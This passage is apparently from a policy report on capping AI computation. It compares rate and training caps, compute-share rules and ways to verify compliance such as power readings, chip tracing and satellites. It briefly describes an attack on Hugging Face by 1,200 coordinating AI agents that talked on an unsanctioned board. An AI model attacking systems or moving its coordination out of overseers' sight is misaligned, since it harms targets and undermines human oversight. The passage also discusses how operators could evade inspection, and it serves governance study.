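The cap would therefore mainly limit how many copies can work together, and it would allow a great many. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s to write 50 tokens per second. Even if each of the 1,200 agents behind the Hugging Face attack had needed a hundred times that, the group would have used about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is half a percent of the cap and below the level at which Aguirre would require a report.

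Under the same assumption, the 2023 figure of 10^16 FLOP/s would have allowed only 25 agents at a time. Whether a cap that low would make popular chatbots illegal depends on what counts as one system. Two strangers' conversations with a chatbot don't affect each other, so under Aguirre's definition each has its own rate. Agents that read one another's messages do affect each other, so their computation counts together. The rule could in principle restrict a coordinated swarm much more than a service with the same number of separate users. But a regulator would have to know which agents were communicating, and the July agents communicated on a board that OpenAI had not sanctioned.

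The 2023 essay also suggests a minimum time between computations for any model above a certain size, which would slow every copy directly. At seven tokens per second, a 10,000-token answer would take 24 minutes, compared with a little over three minutes at 50 tokens per second. This limit would suit the goal of giving people time for oversight much better than the 2025 cap does, but it would also slow answers for every harmless user.

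Aguirre now intends the caps mainly to guard against runaway progress to superintelligence. He acknowledges that a computing limit is unlikely to prevent AI that could cause serious disruption unless the limit is quite low.

### Caps on training

No jurisdiction appears to have adopted a cap on how fast AI systems run. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of the thresholds in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom attaches a duty to inference. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, which gives its developer extra obligations but doesn't forbid the model. A US order required developers to report training above 10^26 FLOP, but the government has since revoked it. Britain's code of practice is not binding. The paper compares only these three jurisdictions, so a cap could exist elsewhere.

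Most proposals for stricter laws also focus on training. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight plans for international agreements and found four with specific thresholds. Only two of those, Aguirre's plan and *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025), would cap the rate of computation.

| Proposal | Banned total (FLOP) | Banned rate (FLOP/s) | Where licensing or monitoring starts |
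|---|---|---|---|
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 | None | Not specified |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10^24 | None | 10^22 FLOP, or a cluster of 16 H100s |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^19 | 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 | 10^20 | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s |

Miotti's views on the right limit for training compute seem to have changed. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), written for Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, recommends a worldwide ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, except in a single international laboratory. This limit is a thousandth of the one in *A Narrow Path*. It also calls for regular emergency drills, in which a regulator might have OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes.

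MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the lowest limit in the table, 10^24 FLOP. A training run of that size costs around a million dollars and uses about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1. MIRI does not think today's best models are dangerous in the relevant sense. It still chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would need, and nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists.

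The limit on unmonitored clusters supports the limit on training. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s running constantly at peak speed would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At a more realistic 40% of peak speed, they would need five years. But the same chips have enough memory to run DeepSeek-V3.

MIRI's draft would let people keep using models that existed before the agreement, however large, and sets no limit on how fast they run. It would therefore not slow an attack by an existing model, but it is meant to stop anyone from building a more capable attacker. Developers can also add abilities to an existing model by fine-tuning it, which Ansari notes typically takes less than 1% of the original training computation, so MIRI would ban further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP.

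### Dividing up a company's computing

Governments could also control what companies use their computing for, without limiting the total. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* several ways for the United States to slow the development of advanced AI. The paper begins with a temporary pause, during which companies would have to use all their computing to serve outside customers.

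A longer-lasting rule would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. It would also bar them from training on their customers' data or buying AI-generated data from outside, because either would let them use the 70% to improve their own models.

Companies would have to publish the code and results from the safety share, with a few exceptions, because auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from other AI research. Publication would discourage companies from using the share to improve their models, since they would pay the full cost and give the benefits to their competitors. AI Futures Project would start the share at about 5%, to find out how much capabilities research passes as safety research, before raising it to 25%.

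To estimate the effect, the group put these shares into its forecasting model. The group assumed that the rule starts when AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. It also assumed that published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of computing would, so companies would advance as if they used a tenth of their computing for capabilities research. The forecasts use median parameters chosen by two of the group's members, so they show what those members' beliefs imply and are not a test of the policy.

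AI Futures Project doubts that a constant share would slow progress at the right time. Suppose AI would take twelve months at full speed to get from automated coding to an intermediate level, and three more months to surpass the best human experts at nearly everything. A rule that made both stages four times slower would add 36 months to the first but only nine to the second. The group thinks the later stage is more dangerous, and that extra time would be worth more then because better AI could help with safety research.

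Another of its proposals, which would have more effect in the later stage, is to let companies use AI for their own AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. The faster AI progresses, the further a nine-month-old model falls behind the newest, so the rule would slow research little when progress is slow and a lot when it is fast. Auditors would have to recognise when a model was helping with AI research, which is harder than measuring how much computing goes to customers.

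The group's preferred system would limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing a permanent AI takeover, and the government would cap it at, for example, 1% a month on average. That cap looks too loose to meet AI Futures Project's goal of holding the total risk to around 40%, because three companies at 1% a month each would reach 40% after about 17 months. The group assumes that the dangerous period would last 18 months even at full speed. Slower development would lengthen that period and require a stricter cap.

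None of these rules slows a finished model. The 70% minimum could increase the amount of AI in use, because companies would have to move computing from research to customers. An attacker with access to a commercial model would see no difference until the next model was delayed. The delay may also be short if other countries don't join in. The group estimates that China would catch up in about a year if American development stopped.

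### How fast a fixed cap would weaken

A fixed cap on computation loosens as algorithms improve, and a power limit loosens even faster because chips improve too.

Estimates of both trends vary widely. Aguirre cites research in which the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. MIRI cites a 2024 estimate of a factor of about three a year for language models and says newer data suggest a much faster trend. The table also includes a tenfold yearly improvement as an example of a much faster trend.

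NVIDIA's B200 chip does about 1.6 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as its H100, introduced two years earlier. At that rate, energy efficiency doubles in three years. Aguirre also cites a 30% yearly fall in the cost of a given level of computing performance. If the energy needed for that performance fell as quickly, efficiency would nearly triple in three years.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Effective loosening of a FLOP/s cap after three years | Effective loosening of a power cap after three years |
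|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 16 times | 31 to 46 times |
| 3 times | 27 times | 54 to 79 times |
| 10 times (illustrative) | 1,000 times | 2,000 to 2,900 times |

Under the middle estimate, a system running at 10^20 FLOP/s in three years could do what takes 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s today. These figures are only a rough guide to a cap on running speed, because the estimates of algorithmic progress measure the computation needed for training, and running costs can fall at a different pace. In AISI's Zero Energy test, the typical cost of an attack fell by more than half from one model to its successor, but that is a single task.

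Supporters of caps reply that governments can lower them. Aguirre would let an international agency do so when algorithms improve, and Miotti and MIRI also expect regular updates. To cancel out a threefold yearly improvement, the agency would have to cut the rate cap from 10^20 to about 3.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s within three years. Systems that were legal when built would have to shrink to about a 27th of their size. Their owners would lobby hard against this and could point to the uncertainty in the estimates.

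MIRI would also restrict research on algorithms to slow their improvement. Under its draft agreement, monitored training runs could use only algorithms that existed before the agreement. This could keep a fixed cap effective for longer, but inspectors would have to monitor research as well as chips.

### Checking compliance

An inspector can take power readings without seeing a company's models or data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes how to estimate the number of operations by multiplying the power, the time and the operations the chip performs per joule. The operations per joule change with clock speed, temperature and the type of work, so the estimate can be wrong. The illustrative 700-watt chip uses 27% less energy per operation at 58% of its full clock speed, so an inspector who assumed full-speed efficiency would miss 27% of its operations.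 If the chip spent its time waiting for memory, the inspector would overestimate its operations.

An inspector can allow for this by assuming the chip runs at the best efficiency it could achieve. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives this kind of upper bound on the amount of hidden computation consistent with a power record. Such a bound protects the inspector from being fooled, but if it is loose, honest operators may also fail the check.

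Electrical measurements can be better at recognising the type of work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current sensor to the supply of one H200 and recorded its normal, declared work. Software trained on those recordings flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods in which the chip was secretly training a small model. It failed without warning if the operator was already training a model during the original recordings. The method could help enforce a ban on training, but it doesn't measure how fast a chip does permitted work.

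Counting chips gives an upper limit on what a country or company could compute. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. If those were all H100s, they would be enough for ten systems at Aguirre's rate cap. Chip counts also don't show how the owners have connected the chips or what they run on them.

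Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection works fairly well down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to hide the site. A data centre at Aguirre's cap would be ten times that size. But his reporting threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s equals only 1,000 H100s, which can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket.

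Improvements in chips weaken the argument that governments can simply lower the caps. If the agency cut the rate cap threefold each year, the cap would reach the equivalent of 10,000 H100s in about two years. By then, newer chips would fit that much computing into a smaller building that uses less electricity, so a cheater could break the rule from a site that satellites might not find.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes "compute accounting", a way for auditors to check the records of a known data centre. The owner keeps a register of what every chip did, and inspectors repeat some of the work to confirm it. The owner then has to show that the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

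Auditing past computing work is a much better way to enforce a cap on training than a cap on speed. A training run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 280 million H100-hours at peak speed. If auditors could account for 99% of a year's work at a site with 200,000 H100s, the missing 1% would be 17.5 million H100-hours, far too few for the run. But the owner could use those hours to run all 200,000 chips as one system, at twice Aguirre's rate cap, for more than three and a half days. That is longer than the whole attack on Hugging Face, which took 59 hours. To enforce a speed limit, inspectors would need continuous monitoring or chips that can't connect into a system above the cap.
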